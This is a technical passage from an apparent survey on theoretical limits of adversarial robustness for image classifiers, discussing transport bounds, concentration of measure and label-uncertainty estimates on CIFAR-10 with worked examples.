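The later evidence better fits the narrower claim that 50,000 images are too few for standard networks trained in the usual way. Extra photographs and generated images both improved robustness, as they should if the usual training makes poor use of the original images. The robust accuracy of 70.69% is far below the 96% that ordinary networks reach on unperturbed images, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the cause is too little data, the training method or a limit set by the images themselves.

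Schmidt and colleagues had suggested two reasons why their lower bound might not hold for image classifiers. The noise in real images could be much smaller than the theorem assumes, or an algorithm could use prior knowledge about the class means that occur in real images. Convolutional layers already build in some knowledge of images by treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that building in more could improve robustness. The rise from 47% to 70.69% is compatible with either explanation.

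### Can the model set a limit on robust accuracy?

Putting the measured class means and covariance of an image dataset into the formula for the robust Bayes error does not give a lower limit on the robust error for those images. In the model behind the formula, no classifier beats the best linear one even without an adversary, but neural networks easily beat it on CIFAR-10. In the example with cut-off coordinates, the formula gives a minimum robust error of 50%, but a simple classifier makes almost no errors.

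The transport bound avoids this problem because it holds for any pair of class distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They compared it with the errors of the best robustly trained networks of 2019. The gap between the networks' errors and the bound widened as the attack budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10.

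The bound is positive only if the dataset contains confusable pairs, images of different classes that the adversary can make identical. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images are confusable only if each of their 3,072 pixel values differs by at most 16/255, about 6% of the range. Two values drawn uniformly from the range are that close about 12% of the time. Even if only 20 of an image's values varied independently, the chance that all 20 were that close would be about 5 in 10¹⁹. Two classes of CIFAR-10 training images form 25 million pairs, so one would expect no confusable pairs except near-copies with different labels.

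When the classes in a dataset are this far apart, the transport bound is zero and some classifier labels every image in the dataset correctly under attack. A network may not be able to learn such a classifier, which could store the images and give every point within ε of a stored image that image's label.

### Why a finite dataset can hide the limit

The lowest robust error on a dataset differs from the lowest robust error on the distribution behind it, because a classifier that stores the dataset may do badly on new images. The classifier with the lowest robust error on the distribution has the same robust error, on average, over randomly drawn datasets. On each dataset, the best classifier for that dataset does at least as well. A transport bound computed from a dataset is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest robust error on the distribution.

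The transport bound computed from a dataset can be much lower than the lowest robust error on the underlying distribution. Consider two Gaussian classes with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5 and every coordinate of μ equal to +1 or −1. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 1 can shift both class means to the origin, so the lowest robust error on the distribution is 50%. But the adversary can make two inputs from different classes identical only if they differ by at most 2 in every coordinate. This happens with probability 0.21 in a single coordinate and below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ in all 10,000, so no dataset of realistic size contains such a pair. The bound for the dataset is therefore zero, although no classifier can do better than guess on new inputs under attack.

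A positive bound from a large dataset is therefore strong evidence that some robust errors are unavoidable, but a bound of zero is not evidence that a robust classifier for new images exists. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest using the bound to identify budgets at which robust classification is possible, which is correct for the images in the dataset. For the distribution, the gap between the networks and the bound could be due to poor training, confusable images missing from the dataset, or both.

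### Limits from concentration of measure

Researchers have also sought a limit on robustness by assuming that every classifier misclassifies some clean inputs. If these inputs form a region with probability α, the adversary can succeed on any input within distance ε of that region. Suppose that widening any region of probability α by ε raises its probability to at least h. Then every classifier with a standard error of at least α has a robust error of at least h. For a single isotropic Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the isoperimetric inequality gives h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ). With α = 1% and ε = σ, h is about 9%.

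In this argument, a perturbed input is misclassified if the classifier's output differs from the true label of the perturbed input, not the original. The definition that uses the original input's label is equivalent as long as small perturbations don't change the true label.

Zhang and Evans object that h depends only on the inputs and not on their labels. Randomly relabeling all the images would make the classification task hopeless but leave h unchanged. The region that grows least may also be one where no sensible classifier would make its mistakes. They prove that for two isotropic Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 adversary, this region is a half-space on the far side of one class, away from the boundary between the classes. It contains the inputs that are easiest to classify.

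For example, suppose the class means are 3 units from the origin, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the adversary can move an input by up to 2 units. Choosing the far half-space to have probability 1% gives a lower bound of 24% on the robust error. If a classifier instead makes its 1% of mistakes in a strip along one side of the true boundary, the adversary succeeds on 32% of inputs. The 24% bound is valid, but it corresponds to a classifier that fails only on the clearest examples.

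The bound also doesn't constrain a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs. For Gaussian inputs, h approaches zero as α does. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out robust classification, but it does mean that robustness requires a very low standard error. How low depends on the budget.

### Taking ambiguous images into account

To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans consider only error regions with enough ambiguous images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

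1 − (share of people who choose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people call a picture a cat and 10% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.2 when the official label is "cat" and 1.8 when it is "dog". A value of 1 means that another label is as popular as the official one.

The shares come from CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% are above 0.7. (The paper also reports about 400 images above 1.2, which contradicts the 2% figure, since 2% is only 200 images.) The average label uncertainty is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassify without an attack.

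Zhang and Evans therefore considered only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, and looked for the one that grows least. They estimate that classifiers with a standard error of at least 8% can't exceed about 82% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Without the condition on label uncertainty, the estimated limit is about 90%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

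The 82% limit applies only to classifiers that have a standard error of at least 8% and make their mistakes on sufficiently ambiguous images. Other classifiers could exceed it. The estimate may also be too low for the classifiers it covers. Zhang and Evans built their regions by adding hypercubes one at a time, each where it seemed best, and this search can miss a region that grows less, which would make the true limit higher.

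Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain the fragility of robust networks better than concentration does. They tested how a network performs if it can decline to classify such images. When the network of Carmon and colleagues skipped the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the network got roughly 4,050 images wrong under attack and that about 170 of the 200 skipped images were among them, so the most ambiguous images accounted for about 4% of these errors.

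Milder ambiguity could account for more of the network's failures, but not for most of them. Fewer than 20% of the test images have a label uncertainty of 0.1 or more, while the network failed on 40.5% of the test images under attack. More than half of its failures must therefore have been on images to which over 90% of people gave the official label.
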